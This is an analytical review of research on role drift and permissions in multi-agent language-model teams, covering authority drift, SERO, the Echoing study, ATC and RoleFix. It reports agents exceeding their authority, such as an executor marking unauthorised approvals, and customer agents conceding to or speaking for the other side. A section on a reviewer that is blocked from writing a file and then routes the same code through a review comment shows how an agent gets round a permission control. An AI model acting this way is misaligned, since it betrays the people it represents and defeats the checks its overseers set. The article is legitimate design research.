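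Sub-agents' permissions also depend on the session that starts them. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the main conversation's permissions and have further restrictions on their tools. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex reapplies the sandbox and approval choices the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. A reviewer configured as read-only might therefore be able to write if the user has allowed writes in that session.

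*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *authority drift* for permissions that widen as agents delegate work. In one example, an agent permitted to inspect files ends up able to edit production settings. The paper proposes tying each permission to a particular agent, task and scope, and checking it before every critical action. An agent repairing a login fault could then write only under `src/auth/`, and a cleanup agent could remove only temporary files. The software would block the cleanup agent from deleting a failing test. The paper presents the procedure as an illustration and warns that an action can pass a local check and still be unsafe in its meaning.

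### Fixed contracts for a changing team

Permissions are harder to maintain if the team itself changes. Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, built a system called SERO that adds and removes roles automatically during training. It stores each role as a card with a prompt, a list of capabilities, a type and a flag that can protect the role from removal. A small trained controller proposes each change. SERO keeps a change only if it passes a test on the current task and preserves five contracts:

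- **Capability:** at least one role remains for every required kind of expertise.
- **Communication:** the roles can still pass work to each other in their declared formats.
- **Validation:** a role that can catch errors remains available.
- **Aggregation:** one protected role gives the final answer.
- **Output protocol:** the answer keeps the format that the benchmark or application expects.

Ge and Guo use "role drift" to mean damage to this structure, such as the loss of a necessary role. The five contracts do little about a different problem, in which an agent does a colleague's job. In SERO's starting team for planning tasks, the validator has instructions to supply a corrected answer if it finds a mistake. If nobody has proposed a time for a meeting, the validator must work one out itself. A validator that solves the whole problem is therefore consistent with all five contracts.

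The evidence that the contracts improve results is also limited. Ge and Guo didn't test SERO with all five removed. When they turned off protection, scores fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points, in a single run per benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A worse result came from a baseline that changed the team at random and kept every change, whatever its effect on the score. One of its three runs with Qwen3-8B solved only 0.56% of the planning tasks exactly, compared with about 15% in each of the other two.

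Ge and Guo don't explain the collapse. The random baseline protected the role that gives the final answer, so losing that role can't be the cause. It didn't guarantee that every kind of expertise would survive, so it may have deleted the agents that did the planning. The run suggests that automatic changes need some restraint, but it doesn't show which of the five contracts matters.

On the same planning tasks, SERO made no lasting changes to the team in any run with Gemini or GPT-4o mini. With Gemini, it still scored 12.9 points higher than a version whose roles were frozen from the start. That gain must have come from another part of the system, probably its scores for how useful each role has been.

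### Limiting actions and limiting advice

All of these mechanisms could be in place for the login team without preventing the reviewer's patch from reaching the product. Suppose the team uses a shared record like PatchBoard's, where only the engineer can write under `/files` and only the reviewer can write under `/reviews`. The reviewer finds that the counter never resets and proposes this change:

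```json
[{"op": "replace",
  "path": "/files/limit.py",
  "value": "import time\nfrom collections import defaultdict\n..."}]
```

The kernel rejects it because the path belongs to the engineer. The reviewer then puts the same code in a review:

```json
[{"op": "add",
  "path": "/reviews/-",
  "value": {"verdict": "changes_requested",
            "comments": "Replace limit.py with:\n\nimport time\nfrom collections import defaultdict\n..."}}]
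```

This patch has the right form and goes to a permitted place, so the kernel accepts it and wakes the engineer. The engineer copies the code into `limit.py`, which it is allowed to change. The log correctly records who made each edit, but the reviewer decided what the new code would be.

The rejection might even encourage this. PatchBoard shows workers the reasons for recent rejections, and a model that is told it can't write to one place may try another. The state machine also gives the engineer an incentive, because the task can't leave the review loop until the reviewer approves, and pasting in the code the reviewer wrote is probably the surest way to get approval. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents behave this way.

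Write permission still helps here, because the reviewer can't change the code unnoticed and the engineer can examine, test or refuse the patch. A reader of the log can also compare the comment with the engineer's next edit. But these safeguards against the reviewer's mistakes work only if the engineer exercises some judgment, and a model that treats the comment as a request from its user may not.

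One of PatchBoard's examples shows why designers can't simply forbid advice. The actor agent tries to put an apple on the dining table before walking there. The verifier marks the move as inadmissible and asks for a repair, and the kernel accepts the verifier's repair hint as a separate update to the record. The actor then goes to the table and finishes the task. Giving the hint is part of the verifier's job, and without it the actor might have repeated the mistake.

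A designer can limit the reviewer's advice by restricting what the engineer reads. The reviewer could write anything in its comments, but the engineer would see only the verdict, the file, the line number and the name of a failing test. PatchBoard's read contracts could enforce this, and OpenAI's handoff filters could do something similar for a conversation. The engineer would then have to work out the repair without being told that the counter never resets, so the team might need another round or two.

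## Does making each agent state its role keep it in role?

A role field requires an agent to write down its role before every message, which is meant to make the agent less likely to lose track of it. Unlike permissions and handoff rules, which restrict what an agent can do, the field can only influence what it writes.

The main evidence comes from *Echoing*, a 2025 paper from Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues paired agents with different interests, counted how often one started to talk like the other, and then tested whether a role field reduced this.

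### A customer and a seller with private goals

In most of the study's conversations, a customer agent deals with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and receives only the text of the other's messages. The two agents represent different people, unlike the planner, engineer and reviewer in the login example, who are teammates. A customer agent that starts to speak for the seller may therefore let down the person it is buying for.

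The hotel prompts give the two agents different interests. The customer has a budget of $150 a night, gains one point for every dollar below it and loses one for every dollar above. It also gains five points for Wi-Fi, which it needs, and three each for breakfast and late checkout, which it would like. The hotel agent gets 10 points for a booking, 0.1 for each dollar of profit and one for each extra it sells. The two compete over the price, but both can gain points from a room with breakfast.

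Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 versions of the customer, using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta and counting different reasoning settings separately. Each version faced three sellers (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 66 configurations. Three kinds of purchase and three versions of the role prompt bring the total to 594 combinations. The study has over 2,500 conversations, or roughly four per combination, so its broad averages are more reliable than the rate for any one combination.

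The shortest role prompt for the hotel customer is "You are a customer agent." A longer one adds that the agent needs a room and wants the best value. The most explicit one specifies that the agent represents only the customer's interests and isn't responsible for the hotel's revenue.

The rest of the customer's prompt stays the same and includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments." This is an odd thing to tell a guest, since hotels assign the rooms. "Customer agent" could also mean someone who works in customer service. Prompts like these may have caused some of the echoing, though Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that it isn't merely a product of poor experimental design.

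### What counted as echoing

Shekkizhar and colleagues define *echoing* as a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on characteristics of its partner, so that its language or decisions fit the partner's role better than its own. In one conversation, the hotel agent confirmed a booking for a Mr. Smith at $140. The customer agent repeated the confirmation and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

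That slip came after the two had agreed on a price, so it probably cost the customer nothing. In a car sale, echoing seems to have helped the customer. The seller wanted $35,500 for a Toyota and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied as if it were the dealer and offered to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The seller accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

In one of the more serious cases, a customer agent running on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was supposed to buy lithium-ion cells. When the seller said its catalogue had no details for them, the customer switched to the seller's role and wrote a sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

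A second model, GPT-4o, judged the conversations. It read each one in full, together with a description of both roles and a list of warning signs, such as a customer saying "Our hotel offers". Its verdict has three parts:

EchoEvalLM(H, Iᵢ, Iⱼ) = {σ, aₑ, mₑ}.

Here H is the conversation, and Iᵢ and Iⱼ are the two identities. σ is 1 if the judge finds that an agent left its role and 0 if not. The agent that left its role is aₑ, and mₑ is the first message that shows it. Because σ is only 0 or 1, a single out-of-role sentence counts as much as a customer that acts as a seller for the rest of the conversation.

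### How reliable was the judge?

Shekkizhar and colleagues report that AI researchers classified a sample of 150 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 91.1%. No number of agreements out of 150 gives that percentage, since 136 would be 90.7% and 137 would be 91.3%. The detailed results match a sample of 90, with 30 conversations from each kind of purchase and 82 agreements. Perhaps these detailed results date from an earlier round of checking.

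If the sample was 90 conversations, the judge found echoing in 45, and the human reviewers agreed on 39 of those. They also found two cases the judge had missed. This agreement is more than enough to distinguish a model that usually echoes from one that rarely does.

The measured rate of echoing varied with the model used as judge. On a sample of 100 conversations from each domain, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0%, a model listed as GPT-120B in 38.3%, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that their main results, which used GPT-4o, may underestimate echoing because it flagged the fewest cases. But human reviewers flagged slightly fewer than GPT-4o in the sample they checked (41 against 45), so the other judges may have flagged too many.

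The judge scored only conversations that ended in a completed transaction, which were 93.2% of the total. A developer who checked only whether bookings were completed would therefore have missed every case of echoing in the results. But because the judge didn't score the failures, the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail. The researchers also don't show that echoing made the completed deals worse on average, although they found that outcomes varied a lot within the same setup.

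### Which models echoed, and when

Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the domain. The table gives the rates Shekkizhar and colleagues report for individual customer models, before they added a role field.

| Customer model | Echoing rate | Average turn of first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the purchase | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies | 7.6 |
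| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the purchase | about 3 to 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the purchase | about 3 to 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | not stated |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | not stated |

The two Llama models are older and weaker than most of the others but echoed less than many of them. This suggests that training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each echoed at rates that differed by about 43 percentage points between kinds of purchase.

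Letting a model reason before it replied lowered the average echoing rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% with low, medium and high reasoning effort. More explicit role prompts helped somewhat, but echoing persisted even when the prompt told the customer that it wasn't responsible for the seller's success.

Echoing was much less common in medical consultations between a patient agent and a doctor agent. In one consultation, though, the patient agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, began to interpret its own test results for the doctor, saying "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

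On average, the first echo came at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model may pay less attention to its instructions as the conversation grows. A simpler explanation also fits the timing. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so by turn 7 or 8 the two agents were often close to a deal. At that point a seller confirms the details, thanks the customer and offers further help, and the customer's model could easily continue in the same style. Testing longer negotiations would help separate the two explanations. Echoing should still start around turn 7 if attention is the problem, but should start later, near the end of the conversation, if the closing courtesies are the cause.

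### A role field and a message field

For the remedy, each agent had to reply in a format with two fields. A customer's reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "role": "Customer agent booking a hotel room",
  "message": "Could you include breakfast at that price?"
}
```

The schema describes "role" as a short description of the agent's identity or role, and "message" as the complete reply. The harness passes only the message text to the other agent, so any benefit from the role field must come from its effect on the agent that writes it. Because the field accepts any string rather than one permitted value, an agent can state the wrong role.

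With this format, echoing fell to about 9%. The averages of 33% to 38% aren't directly comparable, because they include models that the researchers didn't test with the role field. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 24 configurations with GPT and Sonnet models, and left out the Gemini models because of failures when they tried to combine tools with structured output. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed more than any other model, so leaving it out would have lowered the average even if the role field had no effect.

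The fair baseline is the echoing rate of the same 24 configurations without the role field. The paper's text doesn't give this number, but the rates for individual models give some idea of it. GPT-5 already echoed in 2–10% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 5–13%, so a rate of 9% would be little or no improvement for either. GPT-4o averaged 33% over the three kinds of purchase, so it had much more room to improve.

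The midpoints of these three models' ranges average about 16%. The real baseline could be higher or lower, since it also depends on Sonnet 4 and on how many settings of each model the test included. A fall from 16% to 9% would still be worthwhile, but much smaller than a fall from 38%.

The choice of judge also matters more when the rate is this low. In the comparison of judges, GPT-4.1 flagged about 1.65 times as many conversations as GPT-4o. If that ratio held for the structured conversations, GPT-4.1 would find echoing in about 15% of them. The human reviewers also found echoing in 2 of the 45 conversations that the judge had not flagged. Misses at a similar rate would add about four points to the 9%, while false alarms would reduce it. The role field probably reduced echoing, but it's hard to say by how much.

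### What the test leaves out

The new format required the agents to write JSON, separate their message from other information and state a role. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the role statement, but neither the main text nor the appendices report a run that used JSON without a role field.

JSON could plausibly help on its own. Many of the echoes are stock customer service phrases, such as an offer of further assistance, and a model filling in a form may be less likely to use them. Zeng compared message formats, but his agents only had to copy facts.

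A better test would give the same models three formats: a message field alone, a role field before the message, and a role field after it. If agents stayed in role as well with the message field alone as with the role field first, stating the role would be unnecessary. If they stayed in role only when the role field came first, the benefit would have to come from writing the role before the message.

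The role fields could also have helped distinguish two kinds of failure. Suppose a customer agent writes "We look forward to welcoming you" under the structured format. If its role field is "hotel booking agent", the model has lost track of its role, and a simple program could detect this and ask for another reply. If the field is "customer agent", the model has stated its role correctly but not followed it. A check of the field would then pass the message, and a person skimming the log might trust it more than an unlabeled one. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report how often either happened in the conversations that still showed echoing.

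### Why stating a role might help

A role field puts the role immediately before the message, while the original instructions get further away with every turn. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on how models drift from their assigned personas. One study found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Another argues that language models lack a way to strengthen their focus on the task when competing material builds up. If either explanation is right, repeating the role should help, because it adds recent text that supports the role.

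Distance can't explain every case, though. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it happened around turn 3 or 4 on average. In a similar example from *SPASM* (2026), a paper on generating conversations between simulated people, a client agent was supposed to receive advice from a responder agent. At turn 3, the client asked, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

A role field could also make the model check whether its planned reply suits its role, which it would otherwise overlook. Shekkizhar and colleagues rarely found this check in the reasoning that some models produced before replying. More reasoning might therefore help very little, while requiring the model to state its role at every turn could help a lot.

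But an agent can state its role correctly and still reply out of role. One customer agent running on o3 wrote in its reasoning, "As a customer agent, I want to ensure our conversation feels natural," and then produced a supplier's proposal with prices and delivery terms. The researchers also warn that such reasoning often seemed to justify a decision the model had already made, so it may not show what caused the reply.

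Training probably contributes too. Companies mostly train models to assist people, so the models have much more practice serving customers than being customers. In the study, customer agents echoed more than seller agents in all three kinds of purchase. The researchers chose sellers that rarely echoed, which exaggerates the difference. But GPT-4o, one of those sellers, echoed in 58% of its car purchases when it played the customer.

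The chat format may reinforce this habit. In one reasoning trace, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to ask about a room and then "provide these details back to the user", but only the hotel would receive its message. The model seems to have confused the hotel with the person it was booking for, which is an easy mistake if the harness puts the hotel's messages in the user slot. Having the agent write "customer agent booking a hotel room" just before each reply could make that mistake less likely.

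Adam Earle, who co-wrote the study, emphasizes the models' agreeableness more. In Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, he describes models "so friendly and accommodating that they fall into this fantastic feedback loop". In the article's example, a shopper's agent trying to return a pair of shoes accepts the retailer's 15% fee, suggests a higher one, and finally agrees that the shopper should keep the shoes.

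A role field may do less to stop an agent from giving in to the other side than to stop it from speaking as the other side. A customer agent could correctly describe itself as a customer and still agree to a bad deal. The study would have missed some of these cases, because its human reviewers had instructions not to count a compromise as echoing. Salesforce nevertheless suggests that standard message formats could provide communication "without the identity confusion", though its researchers still found echoing in about 9% of conversations. The company also has a commercial interest in this solution, because it plans to build the formats into its own products.

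### A reminder that made things worse

Before settling on the role field, Shekkizhar and colleagues tried what they call *identity refresh*. Every few turns, the harness appended a reminder to the agent's own last message in its history. The reminder was the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" followed by the role prompt.

The agents began to copy the reminder into their messages, just as Cathy copied her own name label in the AutoGen example. One customer agent told the hotel that it had saved the hotel's booking details and asked whether it could help with anything else. Below this, it added the heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent." It stated its role correctly, but after writing a message as if it were the hotel.

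The reminder may also have confused the hotel agent, which received a message telling it that it was a customer agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues say that visible reminders often increased role confusion, although they give no rate. The role field avoids both problems because the agent writes it before the message and the harness removes it before the partner sees the message.

A reminder might still work if the harness put it in the system message, where the agent is less likely to treat it as its own writing. *SPASM* instead presents the history from each agent's own point of view, so that the agent is less likely to treat a slip as a pattern to continue. This targets the feedback loop directly, and a developer could combine it with a role field.

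### Newer models

No one seems to have independently replicated the 9% result. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. GPT-5 already echoed so rarely that its successors may not need a role field for conversations like these. But results differed greatly between developers, so it is risky to assume the same of other models.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) suggests that models still have trouble staying in role. It tested three speech models that can listen and speak at the same time, giving each pair roles such as doctor and patient. One model, PersonaPlex, stayed in role in only about half of its runs. Another, Raon, was the most consistent, and became even more so when its partner kept changing the subject. A partner's behaviour can therefore help a model stay in role as well as hinder it. The models spoke without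 any role fields, so the results don't show whether stating the role would have helped.

A role field may also have an easier job in two-party conversations, because each agent has only one other role to slip into. Maliha and colleagues expect drift to increase as conversations get longer and involve more varied roles.

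## How well do role fields, fixed workflows and message checks hold in larger teams?

Agents that openly disobey their roles account for only a small share of failures in existing frameworks. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in logs from seven frameworks into 14 types, and "disobey role specification" made up 1.5% of them. The rate depended heavily on the model. They recorded 4 such failures per 100 logs in ChatDev and 1 in MetaGPT when the agents ran on a Qwen model, but 45 and 12 when they ran on CodeLlama, an older and weaker model. With both models, ChatDev's agents, which converse, violated their roles about four times as often as MetaGPT's, which exchange documents, but the Qwen counts are tiny and the frameworks differ in many other ways. Rewriting ChatDev's role descriptions helped a little. ChatDev then completed 11 of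 32 tasks instead of 8, and an LLM judge flagged 73 role violations instead of 84.

Researchers have to run the same team with and without a role field or a fixed order of work to find out what it contributes. Maliha and colleagues did this while testing their method, Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), which checks each message and rewrites it before the other agents see it.

### Four conditions for a team of twelve

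The basic team has ten agents: a coordinator, a planner, a retriever, an agent that writes to the team's memory and one that reads from it, a verifier, a critic, an executor, a monitor and a summariser. The largest team in the main comparison adds a policy auditor and a domain specialist, and its agents run on models from at least five families.

Four of the conditions are directly relevant to structure. In the first, agents have only their role prompts. The second adds an explicit role field to every message. The third fixes the order in which agents communicate, as MetaGPT does, and the fourth is ATC. The role prompts, tools, context and maximum number of turns are the same throughout.

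Maliha and colleagues don't say whether the model or the harness fills in the role field, or whether the field comes before the message text, so it may not have worked as a reminder of the agent's role.

The table gives the twelve-agent team's results on two benchmarks. EntCollabBench consists of office workflows in which agents have different permissions and some steps need approval. In SWE-bench Verified, the team has to fix real problems reported in open-source software. An automated judge decided whether each turn was in role.

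| Condition | EntCollabBench: turns in role | EntCollabBench: tasks completed | SWE-bench Verified: turns in role | SWE-bench Verified: problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% | 64.1% | 30.7% |
| Role field | 72.6% | 62.9% | 68.9% | 32.6% |
| Fixed workflow | 78.2% | 66.8% | 74.0% | 36.4% |
| ATC | 93.5% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 44.2% |

On EntCollabBench, 32.6% of turns were out of role with prompts alone. The role field reduced this share by about a sixth. The fixed workflow reduced it by a third, which still left more than one turn in five out of role. ATC reduced it by four fifths. The four conditions ranked in the same order on a third benchmark, MultiAgentBench.

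The role field's effect here is modest compared with the drop to about 9% in the echoing study, but that study paired a customer with a seller, which differs in many ways from a cooperating team. The experiment also did not test the role field and the fixed workflow together, as a typical framework uses them.

### Does structure weaken as teams grow?

Maliha and colleagues ran the same comparison on two teams of ten, one with a single model for every agent and one with five model families. These are the shares of EntCollabBench turns judged in role:

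| Team | Role prompts only | Role field | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 72.6% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| Ten agents, five families | 69.7% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| Twelve agents, five or more families | 67.4% | 72.6% | 78.2% | 93.5% |

Without ATC, mixing the models lowered scores by two to four points, and adding two agents lowered them by another two or three. The role field's advantage over prompts alone shrank from 6.3 points to 5.2, while the fixed workflow's grew from 10.0 to 10.8. A fixed workflow may therefore keep its advantage slightly better than a role field does. But these are small differences between averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

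Only ATC has results for other team sizes. It kept 92.1% of turns in role with five agents on one model and 91.4% with sixteen agents on mixed models. The study doesn't show how a role field or a fixed workflow would perform in a team of sixteen.

### Disturbing the team on purpose

In a separate stress test, Maliha and colleagues disturbed each task in one of three ways. They asked an agent to do another agent's work, sent a correct intermediate result through an agent that had no authority to act on it, or revised an earlier decision to see whether the agents would follow the new division of labour. The table gives the share of tasks the twelve-agent team completed on EntCollabBench.

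| Condition | Undisturbed | Asked to do another role's work | Result sent through the wrong agent | Earlier decision revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 42.5% | 39.8% | 44.1% |
| Role field | 62.9% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| Fixed workflow | 66.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| ATC | 76.4% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 72.1% |

A request to do another role's work lowered the team's score by 16.7 points with prompts alone, 13.6 with the role field, 8.9 with the fixed workflow and 5.6 with ATC. The workflow may help because the right agent still gets its turn, whatever the confused agent did earlier.

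These figures measure completed tasks, not how often the agent obeyed the request. A team might fail because its verifier agreed to write the plan, or just because the request wasted a turn.

### How ATC scores a message

ATC works on finished messages, so it needs no access to the model that wrote them. Suppose the login team used ATC and the reviewer wrote a replacement patch. Before the engineer saw the message, a *text encoder* would turn it and its context into a vector z, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

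The developers prepare for this by encoding each role's description and some examples of its proper work. From these they build a space of up to 16 dimensions for each role, made up of the directions that characterise it. The software can then measure four things:

1. **Distance from the agent's own role.** This is D_out = ‖(I − P)z‖², where P projects a vector onto the role's own space. It measures the part of the message that lies outside this space.
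2. **Overlap with other roles.** This is D_leak = ‖Qz‖², where Q projects onto the combined space of all the other roles.
3. **Forbidden speech acts.** A classifier estimates, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that the message asserts, verifies, delegates and so on. D_speech adds up its confidence for every act the role may not perform.
4. **Broken rules.** D_rules counts the prohibited behaviours in the message and the required behaviours missing from it.

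Maliha and colleagues combine the four into a score they call role-drift energy:

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 × D_speech + 0.75 × D_rules.

In a pilot study, they labelled turns from two benchmarks as stable or drifted and averaged each measure over the two groups.

| Measure | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from own role | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Overlap with other roles | 0.11 | 0.49 |
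| Forbidden speech acts | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Broken rules | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The average score for a stable turn is 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.36. For a drifted turn it is 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31, or about 1.47.

The encoder's vectors are normalised, presumably to length 1. If so, the first two measures are shares of the vector's squared length. A stable turn has 82% of its squared length inside its own role's space and 11% inside the other roles' space, while a drifted turn has 43% and 49%. Distance and overlap also rise together, with a correlation of 0.76, and Maliha and colleagues conclude that agents drift towards other roles rather than just away from their own. This pattern may be partly built into the measures, because the combined space of nine or more other roles probably covers most of what an agent on the team could usefully write, so a message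 that leaves its own role's space would usually fall inside theirs.

Drifted turns broke an average of 0.31 explicit rules each. Since a turn can only break a whole number of rules, at least 69% of them broke no explicit rule that the software could detect. A checker with only a list of prohibitions and duties for each role would therefore have missed most of the drift in this sample.

In the main experiment, too, the share of turns in role fell further without the measure of distance from the agent's own role (from 93.5% to 80.1%) than without the explicit rules (to 86.8%).

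### How ATC rewrites it

ATC next computes a target for the rewritten message. The target ẑ is the vector z′ within the agent's own role space that minimises

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖².

The first term keeps the target close to the original message, and the second penalises overlap with other roles. The weight λ is 0.5.

For example, suppose the reviewer's space has only two perpendicular directions: "judging code", which no other role shares, and "explaining how code works", which the engineer's space fully contains. The reviewer's message has a component of 0.6 along each, and the rest is new code, which lies outside the reviewer's space. The target drops the new code, keeps the full 0.6 for judging, and reduces explaining to 0.6 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4.

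With λ at zero, the explanation would keep its full weight. A strict ban on overlap would remove it, even though a reviewer has to explain defects. In the twelve-agent team, both alternatives did worse than λ = 0.5, with 86.1% of turns in role for λ at zero and 87.0% for the strict ban.

A language model then rewrites the message, guided by the role, its rules and the target. When the developer can't access the model's internals, this step uses another prompt, and Maliha and colleagues don't explain how the prompt conveys a vector of numbers.

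In one of the published results, an executor was about to mark a request as approved in the shared memory, which it had no authority to do. In the rewritten message, it says it must wait for the memory writer and the verifier. This keeps the unauthorised approval out of the team's records.

Another correction achieves less. A memory writer, which should only record information, had written, "The user should choose option B because it is cheaper." In the corrected version, the memory writer will instead record that option B "has the lowest cost among the available choices". This removes the recommendation, but any agent that reads the note can draw the same conclusion.

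After the rewrite, the software scores the message again and, in the algorithm as printed, releases it whatever the new score is. ATC therefore makes out-of-role messages less common but doesn't block them.

Rewriting can also damage good messages. Maliha and colleagues examined 100 turns in which roles legitimately overlapped and reported harmful corrections in 5.6% of them, or 18.4% with λ raised to 2. A single yes-or-no verdict on each of the 100 turns would give whole percentages, so the researchers may have averaged several ratings.

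### How far to trust the ATC results

The drift score is the weakest evidence for ATC, because ATC rewrites messages to lower it. In the twelve-agent team on EntCollabBench, the average score was 0.41 with prompts alone and 0.11 with ATC. The ATC score is well below the pilot's average of 0.36 for stable turns, although Maliha and colleagues caution that the pilot averages do not set limits for later averages. ATC may have pushed messages closer to the role examples than good work normally requires.

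A separate judge measured the share of turns in role, but the paper doesn't name it or report how often people agreed with it. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that automated judging may introduce bias. Rewritten messages often state what the agent will and won't do, which could lead the judge to count them as in role regardless of the work they contain.

The judge rated a single-agent baseline, which did the whole task alone, as in role on 65.8% of turns, almost the same as the twelve-agent team with prompts only. This is also puzzling, because the agent had no colleagues whose work it could take over, and the paper doesn't say what role the judge held it to.

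The paper's appendix gives the number of model families in each team but doesn't name them, and it refers readers to a configuration file in the released code for the exact versions. The teams fixed between 27.4% and 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems across all methods, far below what leading models achieve in 2026. Two of the comparison methods change a model's internal state, so those runs must have used models that allow this.

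The settings may also have limited the teams. Each turn could produce at most 512 tokens, or very roughly fifty lines of code. Better models with a higher token limit might drift less, or in different ways.

In the paper's additional tests, a condition called "hard role reminder" has exactly the same three figures as the role field: 62.9% of tasks, 72.6% of turns in role and a drift score of 0.35. It is probably the same run under another name, so it doesn't independently confirm the role-field result.

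In another test, Maliha and colleagues removed the rewriting step and still found 82.9% of turns in role, compared with 67.4% when they made no correction. Scoring messages without rewriting them shouldn't change what agents write, so something else in that version must have kept agents in role. It accounts for more than half of ATC's improvement over prompts alone.

Rewriting also gives the model a second attempt at every message, which could improve the work for reasons unrelated to roles. A control in which the model revised each message without role information would have tested this.

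The reported costs are low. The table covers the twelve-agent team on EntCollabBench.

| Condition | Model calls per task | Generated tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 12.4 | 116,000 | 24.3 |
| Role field | 12.6 | 100,200 | 24.8 |
| Fixed workflow | 13.6 | 126,200 | 28.5 |
| ATC | 15.2 | 132,800 | 32.4 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the method. If ATC rewrites every message with another model call, the number of calls should roughly double. At 512 tokens each, 15.2 calls can generate at most about 7,800 tokens, so the token counts presumably include the text that the models read. It is also unclear why the role field reduced the token count by nearly 16,000 when it adds text to every message.

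If the call counts are right, each of the twelve agents spoke about once per task. Maliha and colleagues argue that drift builds up over long conversations, but tasks this short would hardly test that.

A developer could save some computation by rewriting only the messages with the worst scores. When ATC rewrote only messages that scored above 0.50, which made up about a quarter of all turns, 85.1% of turns were in role.

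The order of the first three conditions is easier to believe than ATC's large margin, since Maliha and colleagues had no method of their own to promote among the three. The order is also plausible because a role field only reminds an agent of its job, while a fixed workflow ensures that another agent will do the neighbouring job.

### RoleFix: declaring, detecting and reassigning

The RoleFix system requires agents to state in each message their role and its scope, what they will deliver in this turn, and what they need from others. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols*, which has not been peer reviewed. The login reviewer, for example, might declare that it comments on code without changing it, will deliver a list of defects, and needs the engineer's latest version.

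A program first checks that the three fields are present, that the message's wording suits the role and that the stated dependencies are consistent. If the result is unclear, a language model judges whether the message is aligned with the role or shows minor or major drift. Wang, Cui and colleagues report that 23% of turns needed the language model's judgment.

An agent that has drifted gets an explanation of what it did wrong and a chance to revise its message. If it keeps drifting, the software gives the subtask to a more suitable role and restarts from the last good state. The text and the printed algorithm differ on when this reassignment happens. The text requires repeated drift on the same subtask within three consecutive turns, while the algorithm counts to three without checking whether the subtask was the same or the turns were consecutive. The algorithm also accepts a revised message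 without checking it again.

Wang, Cui and colleagues tested a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, all running on GPT-4, for up to ten rounds per task. The tasks were 100 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and 50 research assignments of their own.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Drifting turns per task | Subtasks redone | Minutes per task |
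|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 52.3% | 18.7 | 34.2% | 28.4 |
| Declarations only | 61.8% | 12.4 | 25.6% | 24.1 |
| Declarations and detection | 68.5% | 8.9 | 18.3% | 22.7 |
| Full RoleFix | 76.1% | 6.1 | 11.8% | 19.2 |

Overall, drift fell by 67.4%. Wang, Cui and colleagues attribute a 33.7% reduction to the declarations, 28.2% to detection and 31.5% to repair. Each figure is relative to the row above it, although they describe all three as relative to the team without declarations. As percentages of the original 18.7 drifting turns, the reductions are 33.7%, 18.7% and 15.0%, so the declarations account for half of the improvement.

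This effect looks much larger than that of the role field in the ATC study, but "drift" covers more here. It includes agents crossing role boundaries, duplicating work, making contradictory decisions and having unproductive debates. Agents that announce what they will deliver and what they need would probably duplicate and contradict each other less, even if they still did each other's jobs. The paper doesn't break the results down by type of drift, so the effect on role boundaries is unknown.

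The result for detection without repair is again hard to interpret, because drift fell from 12.4 to 8.9 turns even though the paper mentions no way for the detector to influence the agents in that condition.

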